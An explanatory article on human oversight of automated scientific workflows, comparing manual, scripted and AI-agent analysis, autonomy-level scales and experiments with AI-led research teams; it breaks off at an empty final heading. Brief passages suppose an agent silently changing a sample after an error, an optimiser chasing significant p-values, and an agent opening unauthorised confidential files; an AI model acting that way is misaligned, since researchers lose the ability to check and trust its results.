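# Human oversight of automated scientific workflows: what to keep manual, what to script and what to delegate to AI

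## Three ways to run a scientific workflow

A scientific workflow is the chain of linked steps, on a computer or at a laboratory bench, that leads from a research question to a reported result. Orchestration is deciding which step runs next, with which inputs and resources, and when to retry or stop. One person does this informally in a small study, but in a large one it can take up much of the scientists' time. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (Shin, Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes materials-discovery campaigns that run across more than ten facilities and need months of manual coordination.

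*A Terminology for Scientific Workflow Systems* (Suter, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) is a vocabulary that developers of workflow software worked out together. It traces the idea of a workflow to the Ford assembly line and the phrase "scientific workflow" to 1996. Its definition of a workflow includes branches, cycles and steps at which a person intervenes. Its definition of orchestration is narrower than the one above and covers deploying, scheduling and executing computations. For a research group, orchestration has to include scientific choices as well, since "run that regression again without the migrants" is also a decision about what runs next.

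In a human-orchestrated workflow, a person decides what runs next during the work, whatever tools carry out the steps. In a scripted workflow, somebody writes the steps and branching rules beforehand, and software follows them. In an AI-augmented workflow, the output of a learned model (a program trained on data) helps decide what runs next. The model is often part of an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. Agents are usually built around a large language model. Most real projects mix all three kinds of workflow.

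### One reanalysis, by hand

Suppose a group wants to reanalyse the China Health and Nutrition Survey, a public dataset that follows the same people over time. The group has to choose a question, construct the sample, specify a model, run the model in batches, interpret the output and write it up. In *HLER*, Zhu and Wang (2026) gave an AI research system a version of this dataset with 285 variables and 57,203 observations from 1989 to 2011.

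A researcher working by hand finds that income is missing for 23% of the observations in her survey data. She can drop those people, estimate the missing values or pick a question that doesn't need income. She restricts the sample to rural adults and fits a regression. One coefficient is hard to believe, so she goes back to the data and notices that one wave of the survey coded occupations differently. She fixes the coding and fits the regression again. The regression is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. But she decided how to get to it as she went, and she didn't write much of that process down.

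This way of working handles surprises well because the person who encounters them knows what the study is for, but it is hard to repeat reliably. Zhu and Wang cite research in which teams given the same data and question reached meaningfully different estimates, and audits that often failed to reproduce published economics findings even where journals required data and code.

### The same reanalysis as a script

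Once the researcher has settled on her steps, she can describe them in a workflow management system, software that runs them in the right order on a laptop, a cluster or a cloud service. Hundreds of these systems exist, and well-known ones include Snakemake, Nextflow, Pegasus and Galaxy.

In Snakemake, which Mölder, Jablonski and colleagues (2025) present in *Sustainable data analysis with Snakemake*, a workflow is a set of rules. Each rule names an output file, the input files it needs and the command that produces the output from them. For the survey, one rule cleans the raw file of a single wave, another merges the clean files into the sample, a third fits the regression for one outcome, and a last one builds the results table. The researcher asks only for the table. As *Scalable Workflows and Reproducible Data Analysis for Genomics* explains, Snakemake starts from the requested file,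 traces back through everything it depends on, and runs only the steps whose outputs are missing or older than their inputs. If the raw file for one wave changes, Snakemake cleans only that wave again, then redoes the merge, the regressions and the table.

The structure behind this is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each job is a point, with an arrow to every job that needs its output. "Acyclic" means that no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, so no job depends, even indirectly, on its own result. A finite set of jobs has an order in which each job comes after those it depends on if and only if the graph has no cycle. Two jobs with no path between them can run at the same time.

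In their training slides, *Snakemake for reproducible research*, Thiébaut and Riudavets Puig warn that a DAG is a work list, not a flowchart. It has no if/else decisions or loops, and every job in it runs exactly once. A rule can still produce many jobs, one for each value of a placeholder such as the survey year, so four rules can produce several hundred regressions.

That holds for the finished graph, but the systems themselves are more flexible. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026), a review of the field, distinguishes workflows from DAGs. Snakemake can pause at an intermediate result and extend the graph according to what it finds there. Nextflow starts a process when data arrives on its input channel. Pegasus plans the run in advance and afterwards mostly monitors, retries and recovers. Suter and colleagues list all four systems as able to follow conditional branches,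 but only Galaxy, which has a graphical interface, as able to hand control back to the user or to an outside program mid-run. So the researcher can write a rule that skips any subsample with fewer than 500 people, but she has to think of it beforehand.

Given the same files and rules, a script repeats the same steps, because each step depends only on the run's current state and latest input. The numbers also match if every step is deterministic, which in practice means fixing the data version, the software versions and any random seeds. Packaging the software in a container helps with only part of this. As Alnasir notes, a container image does not identify the training data, the seed or the hardware, and some calculations on graphics processors and similar chips may not give bit-for-bit identical results.

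### When something unforeseen happens

In 2 of the 14 runs that Zhu and Wang report, the analysis failed because the system's fixed-effects models, which compare each person with herself at other times, did not converge on some sparse subsamples. This kind of failure is common, and it shows fairly clearly how the three ways of running a workflow differ.

A researcher at her desk reads the warning and works out why it appeared. She might widen the subsample, drop it or switch to another model. She knows that each of these choices changes what she is estimating.

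A script handles failures by general rules that somebody wrote in advance. Seqera's *errorStrategy*, a page of the Nextflow documentation, describes the options for a failed task, meaning one whose program ends with a non-zero exit code, which signals an error. By default, Nextflow aborts the whole run. The researcher can instead have it finish the jobs already submitted and then stop, or report the failure in a message and continue, which leaves the failed regression out of her table. Rules can also fix failures that were foreseen. nf-core's *Processes are retrying*, written for a community that shares Nextflow pipelines, describes a default that responds to certain exit codes, typical of a job that ran out of memory, by retrying the job with more memory, processors and time. This works for a job that needed more memory, but a regression on a subsample too small to estimate will fail again.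 Some systems can detect anomalies for which they have no rule. Suter and colleagues write that the scheduler then stays in a "stalled" state until an operator acts.

Those failures are visible, but others are not, because a script catches only the errors that somebody wrote a test for. Suppose the survey uses 99 to mean "no answer" and the cleaning rule treats it as 99 years of schooling. Every program ends normally, and the script produces the same wrong table each time it runs.

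### The same reanalysis with an agent

HLER, Zhu and Wang's system, gives the survey to a team of software agents. Each is a Python program with its own role, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, does the reasoning. In a set order, the agents audit the dataset, profile it, propose questions, collect the data, analyse them, write a draft, criticise it and review it. With the audit, 87% of the proposed questions were feasible, compared with 41% when the same model had only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field. Without the audit, the most common fault was a question about variables that the survey doesn't contain.

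In the case study, the researcher asked for labour economics with a focus on rural women. The system proposed eight questions, seven of them feasible, and she chose the top-ranked one: whether more education reduces the occupational gender gap among rural women in China. One agent built a sample of 19,466 observations and fitted a fixed-effects model, and another wrote a 5,563-word draft. A reviewer agent objected that cause and effect might run the other way and asked for further analyses. After three rounds of revision, the manuscript was 7,282 words long. A typical run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs about a dollar in model fees.

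People act at two gates, one at the choice of question and the other at publication. At each gate, the workflow stops until a named person approves, changes or rejects what comes next. The system decides everything in between, including who is in the sample. The question passed the feasibility screen and then human review despite two problems. A sample of women alone could not show a gender gap, and a fixed-effects model uses only data from people whose schooling changed between waves, which is rare among adults.

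HLER always runs its stages in the same order, so it is really a script with agents inside it. When the estimation failed to converge, HLER logged the error and halted, and the researcher could adjust the sample restrictions and start again. Halting seems the right behaviour, even for a system that advertises automation.

Other agents have more freedom to choose their own steps. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents*, a survey of systems that search for and analyse information, distinguish static workflows from dynamic ones and reserve the name "deep research agent" for systems that plan adaptively and use tools repeatedly. Such an agent could read the convergence error, loosen the sample restriction, refit the model and continue to the manuscript. Sometimes the researcher would have done the same, but the estimate now describes a different group of people. She will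 find out only if the agent keeps good provenance, meaning a record of which data, code, model versions and decisions produced the result.

A second run may also take a different path. Alnasir thinks strict replay of such workflows may be impossible or not desirable, and wants researchers to say which weaker standard they meet: equivalent decisions, statistically equivalent outcomes, or a reconstruction of the evidence behind each decision.

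### The rule that picks the next step

Shin and colleagues put scripts and agents on one scale by treating both as state machines. A finite state machine is M = (S, Σ, δ, s₀, F), where S is the set of states, Σ the set of possible inputs, δ the transition rule, s₀ the starting state and F the set of final states. The transition rule takes the current state and the latest input and returns the next state. In the survey, if the current state is "regressions running" and the input is "last regression finished", the next state is "build the table". A DAG fits this description directly, with its jobs as states and its arrows as transitions. Systems differ in the kind of transition rule they use.

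| Rule | Form | In the survey reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Static | δ: S × Σ → S | The table always follows the regressions |
| Adaptive | δ: S × Σ × O → S, where O is an observation made during the run | Skip a subsample with fewer than 500 people |
| Learning | δₜ₊₁ = L(δₜ, H), where L updates the rule from the history H | Stop trying model types that failed on thin subsamples in earlier runs |
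| Optimising | δ* = arg min J(δ), the rule with the lowest cost J | Search for the order of work that costs least by some measure |
| Intelligent | M′ = Ω(M, C, G), where Ω rebuilds the machine from context C and goals G | Abandon the question halfway, bring in another dataset and redefine "finished" |

The safety of an optimising rule depends almost entirely on J. The search is harmless if J counts computing hours, but if J falls whenever a p-value falls, the system will search for statistically significant results whether or not a real effect exists. Zhu and Wang see a similar danger even without such a rule, because a researcher who tests many machine-made questions and reports only the one that worked is doing a form of automated p-hacking.

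Systems further down the table are harder to check. With a static rule, a reviewer can in principle go through every state and input. Shin and colleagues call verification of the self-rewriting kind undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can always determine whether the system will behave as required. They assert this without proof, but it is hard to see how anyone would check a list of transitions that the system can replace.

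Shin and colleagues place language-model agents in the "intelligent" class, but a workflow can use a language model without belonging there. HLER uses one at nearly every stage, yet it cannot reorder the stages or change its goal, so by the formulas its overall rule is only adaptive. A workflow's size doesn't determine its class either. Several hundred regressions running side by side with different control variables are a parameter sweep, which they count as static.

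### How far the model reaches into the run

Alnasir starts from the learned model and asks how deeply it takes part in controlling the work. He distinguishes four depths.

In its most limited role, AI is a *computational stage* in the workflow. For example, a model might sort every free-text job description in the survey into an occupational category. This is still a scripted workflow by the definition given earlier, because the same steps follow whatever the model returns.

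AI becomes a *decision point* when its output selects from a limited set of predefined options, such as which of three prepared regressions to run. It becomes a *feedback controller* when its output keeps changing the campaign as a whole, by adding or cancelling tasks, altering parameters or stopping it. HLER's reviewer agent comes close to this when it orders new analyses round after round. In *co-adaptation*, the model itself changes as well. For example, a classifier could select the job descriptions that are hardest for it to classify, retrain on the codes researchers assign to them, and use the new version to select the next batch. HLER doesn't do this, since its language model stays the same throughout.

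Human involvement is separate from the depth at which a model operates. In Alnasir's account, a person may approve a model's selections, step in when uncertainty is high or change the objective at any depth, while a fairly simple model may run with nobody watching. If no one checks the occupation classifier and it files market traders under farming, the mistake carries into every regression, even though the AI controls nothing. A feedback controller that has to wait for a researcher's approval before each new regression can alter much more of the run, but it is supervised far more closely. Alnasir describes the depths as his own analytical construct, and nobody has validated them empirically, but they are useful for asking what a model can alter.

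### Automation and autonomy

Automation and autonomy are different properties, though people often treat one as simply more of the other. Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms*, define automation as making a process occur without human intervention, and autonomy as a system's agency over how it acts, which it gets from feedback and adaptive decision-making. People write exact instructions for an automated system, but they give an autonomous system goals and let it choose the steps.

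Automation and autonomy can each exist without the other. A script that fits several hundred regressions overnight is fully automated but has no autonomy, because a perfectly specified process leaves no choices to make. An agent that plans the analysis and sends ambiguous job descriptions to a research assistant for coding has plenty of autonomy, but the workflow is only partly automated. Canty and colleagues run a chemistry platform on which software agents may add or change tasks when an experiment runs into a problem. This saves experiments that a rigid platform would discard, but it makes the work less transparent and not exactly reproducible, because the completed workflow may differ substantially from the one the designer proposed.

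An autonomy level describes how much of a decision a system makes without a person, and a group can set it separately for each decision. At any level, somebody usually has to approve the result. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Accountability is the duty of a person or body to explain a result, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Both matter at HLER's last gate, where a researcher who chose neither the sample nor the model must decide whether a finished manuscript of about 7,000 words, with regression tables, is fit to publish.

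## Dividing a workflow into decisions and giving each a level of autonomy

Autonomy levels apply to individual decisions, so a group has to identify the decisions in its workflow before it can assign levels. These decisions are usually smaller than the stages on a project plan. In the survey reanalysis, for example, "deal with the missing incomes" involves noticing the gaps, working out whose incomes are missing, choosing whether to drop those people or estimate their incomes, and running the code. A researcher might be willing to delegate noticing the gaps and running the code but still want to choose between dropping and estimating herself.

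### From ten levels to four functions

The practice of grading machine control comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, wrote about underwater robots that an operator on the surface cannot easily steer movement by movement. They described ten ways of splitting a decision between a person and a computer. In the simplified form that later work tends to use, they are:

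1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then tells the person.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person if asked.
9. The computer acts, and determines whether to tell the person.
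10. The computer acts and leaves the person out.

For oversight, the biggest step is from level 5 to level 6, because at level 6 the regressions no longer wait for the researcher and run even if she is at lunch. A gate therefore needs level 5 or lower. From level 8 upwards, she also has to know that there is something to ask about.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, also split the work by function, with a separate level of automation for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. For the missing incomes, a script can count the gaps in every wave, a model can look for patterns in whose incomes are missing, the researcher can choose the treatment, and software can apply it. They advised that designers can automate gathering and analysis heavily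 if the system is reliable, but should be more cautious about automating decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. People who only watch a system make decisions tend to lose track of the situation and, over time, lose the skill they would need to take over.

This advice has a weakness in research. Keeping a decision manual protects it from a model's bad recommendation, but the researcher still depends on the model's description of the data. If the model's summary omits that most of the missing incomes belong to the self-employed, she will choose a bad way to handle the missing data, even though she makes the choice herself.

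### Four scales for research

Researchers have since written scales for their own work. Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, adapted the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars to laboratories. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI system. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, grades whole research pipelines from L0 to L4. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses levels 0 to 5 for machines that automate science. The table compares the four scales, in that order, by what each level leaves to the person.

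| Level | Laboratories | User roles | Research pipelines | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All the work | No such level | All the work and every judgement, with ordinary digital tools | Question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | Interpretation, decisions and most of the bench work | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent when needed | Organising the inquiry and making every consequential judgement | Defining the task, supplying inputs, interpreting the result |
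| 2 | Usually interpretation and decisions, or the links between automated steps | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Setting the agenda, verifying results, deciding which branches continue | Controlling the programme and intervening repeatedly |
| 3 | Stepping in as needed, for instance to refill supplies | Consultant: gives feedback and direction, often with no way to take over directly | Supervision, help and exceptions | Setting the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
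| 4 | Stepping in as needed | Approver | Institutional oversight and audits afterwards | Setting broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Stepping in as needed | Observer | No such level | Nothing within the discovery process |

As the row for level 3 shows, a level number means little without the name of its scale. On King's scale, a level 3 machine selects and runs experiments within a space that people defined, which self-driving laboratories already do. On the pipeline scale, L3 requires scientifically credible output without routine human verification, and *AutoResearch AI* treats this as a level that current systems are moving towards but have not reached.

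The same system can receive very different grades. The AI Scientist, a program that Lu and colleagues presented in 2024, goes from an idea through code and analysis to a manuscript. *AutoResearch AI* puts it at L2 because people still have to judge whether its results are valid. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, puts it at L4 because its results feed back into what it does next. Both grades are defensible. The second survey also divides L4 into a mechanical kind, in which the system reruns or refits something to improve an internal score, and a validated kind, in which it revises a hypothesis in response to a physical measurement or an independent checker. A group buying an "L4" system would want to know which kind it is.

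A high level of autonomy doesn't imply good work. King wants autonomy reported separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. On his account, a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. They can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task.

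### What one number hides

The laboratory scale shows the problem with a single grade. Hung and colleagues divide laboratory work into five categories: carrying out processes, analysing data, interpreting data, making decisions, and communication between the steps. Each level sets a minimum for every category, so the overall grade equals the lowest category grade, L = min(l₁, l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅).

One of their examples is a project that optimised how to charge and discharge batteries. Software did all the data analysis, interpretation and decision-making, and machines did most of the physical work, which would qualify for L3. But people had to place the cells in the equipment, start and stop the cycling and declare the experiment complete, so the laboratory reached only L2.

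The L2 grade is misleading for oversight because it implies that scientists make the scientific decisions, and here software made most of them. Hung and colleagues deliberately put everything on one axis as a shorthand for what a laboratory can do. It works for that purpose, but a reviewer can't use it to decide where to look for a mistake.

Other scales also use a single number but define it differently. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) sets the level by the outermost feedback loop that an agent can reliably close without mandatory human help. The computational loop sits inside the experimental loop, which sits inside the loop that sets the scientific agenda. So an agent that sets the agenda must also be able to manage the experiments and the computing.

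Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, reject this ladder. They list six decisions that a workflow can delegate:

- *Access* brings the specimen and the instrument together.
- *Prepare* puts the specimen into the intended condition.
- *Select* picks the next experiment.
- *Acquire* settles how, when and where to measure.
- *Interpret* turns the signal into a statement about the specimen.
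- *Confirm* tests a claim again, for example with a repeat or a different kind of measurement.

A laboratory can delegate these in almost any combination. In one laboratory, a scripted platform may prepare and measure samples while people select the experiments and interpret the results. In another, an optimisation program may select every experiment while a person mixes the chemicals. Neither arrangement is a step towards the other. The nested scale may describe capability fairly well, since running a research agenda seems to require running experiments, but it doesn't describe who decides what in a particular laboratory.

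Xu and colleagues instead propose a profile that records, for each decision, the feedback loop it serves, the interface through which the system acts, the evidence left behind and what people remain responsible for. A group that mainly wants to know who is in control can start by asking who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles execution (including recovery when something goes wrong) and who judges the evidence.

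No single level of autonomy describes HLER, the system that reanalysed the survey. The researcher chose the objective, and a reviewer agent chose the further analyses. Software handled execution, but a failed model went back to the researcher. The reviewer agent judged the evidence in every round, and the researcher judged it only at the end. HLER would probably be level 2 on King's scale, since a person selects the question and approves the result, but between those two steps it behaves much more like level 3.

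The profile also helps to locate a failure. Xu and colleagues separate three kinds of failure, each needing a different repair: the experiment that happened was not the one intended, the experiment ran correctly but didn't address the question, or the record doesn't support the claim. A single performance score falls in either of the first two cases, so it can't distinguish them. It may miss the third because a system can raise its throughput without improving the evidence in its records. Their framework is a proposal, which they apply to 28 published workflows. A profile takes longer to fill in than a single score and can't rank two laboratories, but a research group rarely needs a ranking.

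### Choosing a level

Once a group has listed its decisions, five considerations help it to set the level for each.

Reversibility is the most familiar criterion for setting autonomy. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), written for business computing, bases its levels on how critical an action is and whether it is reversible. At level 3, a system carries out actions of low or moderate criticality and passes on anything outside its domain. It may take highly critical actions only at level 4, within a bounded domain and under a rule about reversibility. In the survey, refitting a regression takes a few minutes, whereas overwriting the only copy of the raw data or submitting a paper is hard to undo. Physical experiments have more steps that are hard to undo because they use up materials and change specimens.

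The harm an error does depends on how many results it affects. A mistake in the sample affects every regression, while a mistake in one chart is confined to that chart. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends the operator role, its lowest level of autonomy, for high-stakes work that needs a lot of expertise and for cases where responsibility would be unclear if the user were absent.

How much autonomy a decision can be given also depends on how easily the result can be checked. *AutoResearch AI* finds higher autonomy more credible in fields whose outputs are structured, executable and quick to verify, such as computing and formal mathematics, and finds less room for it where validation is slow or involves several kinds of evidence. The same contrast exists within a single project, where anyone can confirm in seconds that a regression ran, but an expert may need an afternoon to judge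 whether it was the right one.

Novelty matters because a system's past performance is weak evidence of how it will do on a task nobody has tried it on. King argues that an AI scientist should recognise when a problem lies outside the domain in which people have validated it, and then ask for help. Until systems do this dependably, the group has to identify such problems itself. In the survey, a model that classified occupations well in nine waves can misclassify them in a tenth that used different codes.

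The last consideration is what people learn by doing a task themselves, since somebody has to know enough to review the next result. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends its two lowest levels where users are building a skill. A postdoc who has cleaned twenty datasets loses little by delegating the next one, but a first-year student might miss a good deal of the practice she'll need when she is later responsible for reviewing such work.

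Averaging scores for these five would be misleading, because a good score on one doesn't necessarily make up for a bad score on another. Reversibility, for example, helps only if somebody notices the mistake. The survey script's mistake with the code 99 was trivial to fix, but only once someone had seen it. So a group should ask how it would find out about an error before it relies on being able to undo one.

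The next table applies the considerations to the survey. The numbers in the last column are levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The entries are judgements, and a group with other data or more experienced members could reasonably change several of them.

| Stage | Undoing a mistake | Cost if missed | Checking | Novelty | Learning value | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Easy at first, expensive after months of work | High | Slow, and needs knowledge of the field | High | High | 3: a model offers a shortlist and the researcher picks |
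| Build the sample | Easy to rerun | High, as it changes whom the result describes | Hard, as a wrong sample runs normally | Moderate | High for anyone new to the data | 5: an agent lists every exclusion with a headcount and waits |
| Classify job descriptions | Easy to rerun | Moderate | Easy for a random selection, tedious in full | Low, unless the coding changes | Low after the first hundred | 7: a model classifies them all and reports doubtful cases |
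| Specify the regression | Easy before anyone sees results, awkward afterwards | High | An expert can read the formula quickly | Low for a standard design | High | 4: a model suggests a design and the researcher settles it before seeing results |
| Run the regressions | Easy | Low, mostly computing time | Easy | Low | Low | A script, which leaves no choice to grade |
| Handle a failed regression | Easy if the log is good | High if the fix changes the sample | Moderate | Often high | Moderate | 7 for a simple retry, 5 for a change of sample or model |
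| Interpret the results | Easy until publication | High | Hard | High | High | 2: a model lists rival explanations and the researcher judges them |
| Write the paper | Easy until submission | Moderate | Quick for numbers, slow for claims | Low | High for a student | 5: an agent drafts, and nothing leaves the group without approval |

HLER had gates only at the first and last rows, so there was none in between to catch its women-only sample for a question about a gender gap. A gate after the sample was chosen would have shown the researcher the question alongside a list of exclusions that began with "all men". She might still have missed the problem, but she would have had a much better chance of noticing it there than in a finished manuscript.

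Setting every level of autonomy low is less cautious than it appears. Approving 300 regressions one by one, at two minutes each, would take a researcher ten hours and teach her nothing, and she would probably stop reading long before the end. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of autonomy scales, describes one by Morris and colleagues (2023) that attaches risks to each level, including over-reliance at the first level.

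A group can also limit which actions an agent can take. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls this capacity to act agency, and treats it as a separate control from autonomy. An agent that can only read the survey files and write to its own folder has little agency, and the group may let it run overnight without much worry. If the agent can also send email and delete data, giving it the same level of autonomy requires much more trust.

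### What scientists say they would keep

Hung and colleagues surveyed materials researchers in the spring of 2023 and received 102 responses. Of the 54 experimentalists who answered a question about which tasks they would not want to automate, about 14 (26%) were comfortable with automating everything. The others wanted to keep doing some tasks themselves, such as generating ideas, designing experiments, interpreting data and adjusting a complicated experiment while it runs. In response to a separate question, however, 64% wanted to automate the step that slowed their laboratory down most.

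Some of the reasons had little to do with reliability. A few respondents enjoyed the work and wanted to keep doing it. Respondents also tended to prefer people for tasks they considered unsafe, which surprised Hung and colleagues. One explanation was that robots and people usually share a room, and a robot may not recognise a hazard to the person beside it.

In a survey by Hung and colleagues, self-described experts in laboratory automation had no worries about trusting it, whereas non-experts wanted a non-automated way to validate the results. Experience may build justified trust, or people who trust machines may go into automation, but we can't tell which from the survey. Hung and colleagues warn that recruiting by email and social media may have biased the results, and their survey predates most of today's research agents.

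*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) describes interviews with 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences, conducted by Ai2, a research institute that builds open AI models and scientific tools. Many of the scientists would readily delegate time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and repetitive administration. Their conditions concerned validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

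Several interviewees already check AI answers against the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle errors, and about tools that retrieve only the studies that favour a preferred hypothesis. Even when an answer was correct, they wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for and which files it had opened. The last concern is about agency more than autonomy. An agent could analyse interview transcripts perfectly and still have read confidential files that nobody authorised it to open.

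The 17 scientists Ai2 interviewed disagreed about what to use AI for. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist declined to use it to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about using it to review other people's unpublished work. Views on AI's role in learning depended on the person and the task, as with the student and the postdoc above. One early-career biologist described deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills to teach future students. Ai2 recruited the participants from its existing network and describes the study as exploratory, so the interviews are useful for identifying concerns but not for estimating how common they are.

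Records of use differ somewhat from stated preferences. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring directions, these scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate, although idea generation was among the tasks that people in the 2023 survey wanted to keep. The autonomy scale helps reconcile the two findings, because asking for a list of ideas is level 2 or 3 and leaves the choice to the scientist. For specific research questions, the scientists typically supplied the question and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

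The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same task, they did so more often when a request needed greater expertise, which suggests that people adjust their supervision to the difficulty of the work. They may also have checked answers to the other two-thirds in ways the chat doesn't record, such as opening the cited paper or rerunning the code. Liao and Shan work for OpenAI, which sells the product, and Chatterji is also affiliated with the company.

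*AI in Science*, a Google study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), surveyed more than 600 scientists. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and substantial demand for ways to verify output. If that is right, ease of checking should count for more than it used to when choosing a level of autonomy, because the capacity to check work is getting scarcer.

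### How Anthropic grades its own research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic graded its own AI research and development on a scale of automation from AL0 to AL5. It reported that the share its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" refers to AL4, at which people still supervise.

The rise is steep, but Anthropic is reporting on itself and, as it acknowledges, used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrate AI's part in a task, the reported share is too high. "Leads" is also a weaker claim here than "AI-led" on the pipeline scale, which excludes routine human verification of each step.

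*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that a total can hide lines of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose a laboratory has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI could lead two or three tasks in each line, or it could lead all ten tasks in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. The index is 26% in both cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes publishing levels for each category of task and flagging every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks.

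Nine core contributors to ZGCM-1, an open model for mathematics and search, each rated 11 categories of task in their project on a five-level scale (*ZGCM-1*, 2026). The assigned levels ran from L2, where people specify the procedure and handle exceptions, to L4, where AI plans and carries out work within objectives that people set. The team concluded that a level describes a task better than it describes a whole workflow. These raters were also insiders, but they were people, and nine separate ratings can show where colleagues disagree about who is in control. A research group could copy the exercise in an afternoon with its own list of decisions, and start by discussing the decision on which the ratings differ most.

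## Comparing manual, scripted and AI-run research in experiments

The levels suggested for the survey reanalysis are judgements, and a research group would want evidence for them. The ideal experiment would give the same research question to people, a script and an agent, and have experts score the results without knowing which produced them. Nobody appears to have run it in full, but since 2024 several groups have tested parts of it, mostly in the social sciences, where a lot of data and code is public and analyses are easy to repeat. Their results depend a great deal on the task. An AI system that can rerun a published analysis may still be poor at finding mistakes in it or producing a new study.

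### Teams with and without ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues report the largest of these experiments in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams at seven one-day events. Each team received a published paper from economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code. The team had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding survives a reasonable change of method).

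Thirty-three teams worked without AI, and 35 could use ChatGPT however they liked. The other 35 were "AI-led", so they had to do everything through ChatGPT. They could not read the article or look at the data and code themselves. They could run code on their own computers if ChatGPT had written it and failed to run it. The organisers trusted these teams to follow the rules.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
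|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% (31 of 33) | 91% (32 of 35) | 37% (13 of 35) |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

The AI-led teams did worst on every measure in the table, and their differences from the human-only teams were too large to attribute to chance, except on minor errors. ChatGPT-assisted teams reproduced results about as often and as fast as human-only teams and proposed equally good checks, but they found fewer than half as many major errors. These are errors that could in principle change a paper's findings, such as a mistake in building the main variable.

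That result is reasonably solid, with some reservations. After adjustment for the event, the software and the team's skills, the gap was about one major error per team, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7 (p = 0.006). The unadjusted difference is only just significant (p = 0.049). Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than every other group, so they may have raised the human-only average considerably. Automation bias is one possible explanation for the gap. Another, which Brodeur and colleagues raise, is that people with a strong interest in reproducibility tried harder when they had no AI to share the responsibility with.

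Each event used two papers with coding errors that the organisers had already found but not disclosed. The average team missed 85% of these errors, and even human-only teams missed about 78%, according to a rough calculation from the differences between the groups. Manual review is therefore not guaranteed to work, at least when reviewers have one day and have never seen the paper before. The problem with AI-led teams was that they overlooked real errors; they reported no more false ones than the other teams.

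In focus groups held in 2025, members of AI-assisted teams said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as writing boilerplate code and locating files, and kept control of the reasoning themselves. They also thought ChatGPT had sped them up, but their teams had taken slightly longer on average to reproduce the results, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

The AI-led figures come from old technology. The events ran from February to November 2024, and the teams used six versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-4 and later GPT-4o. People had to upload files to ChatGPT, which ran Python, while the papers' code was in R or Stata. The AI-led teams were also forbidden to look at the data, a rule that a real research group would not impose. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound on what an autonomous system could do. They saw little sign of improvement during 2024, except that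 the gap in reproduction rates narrowed slightly at the last event.

The human teams' 94% came from easy cases, because the organisers had already reproduced the selected results with minimal changes, such as correcting file paths. The sample was also only twelve papers and was not random. Participants became co-authors however well they did, which removed a reason to cheat and perhaps a reason to try hard.

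### What agents could reproduce in 2026

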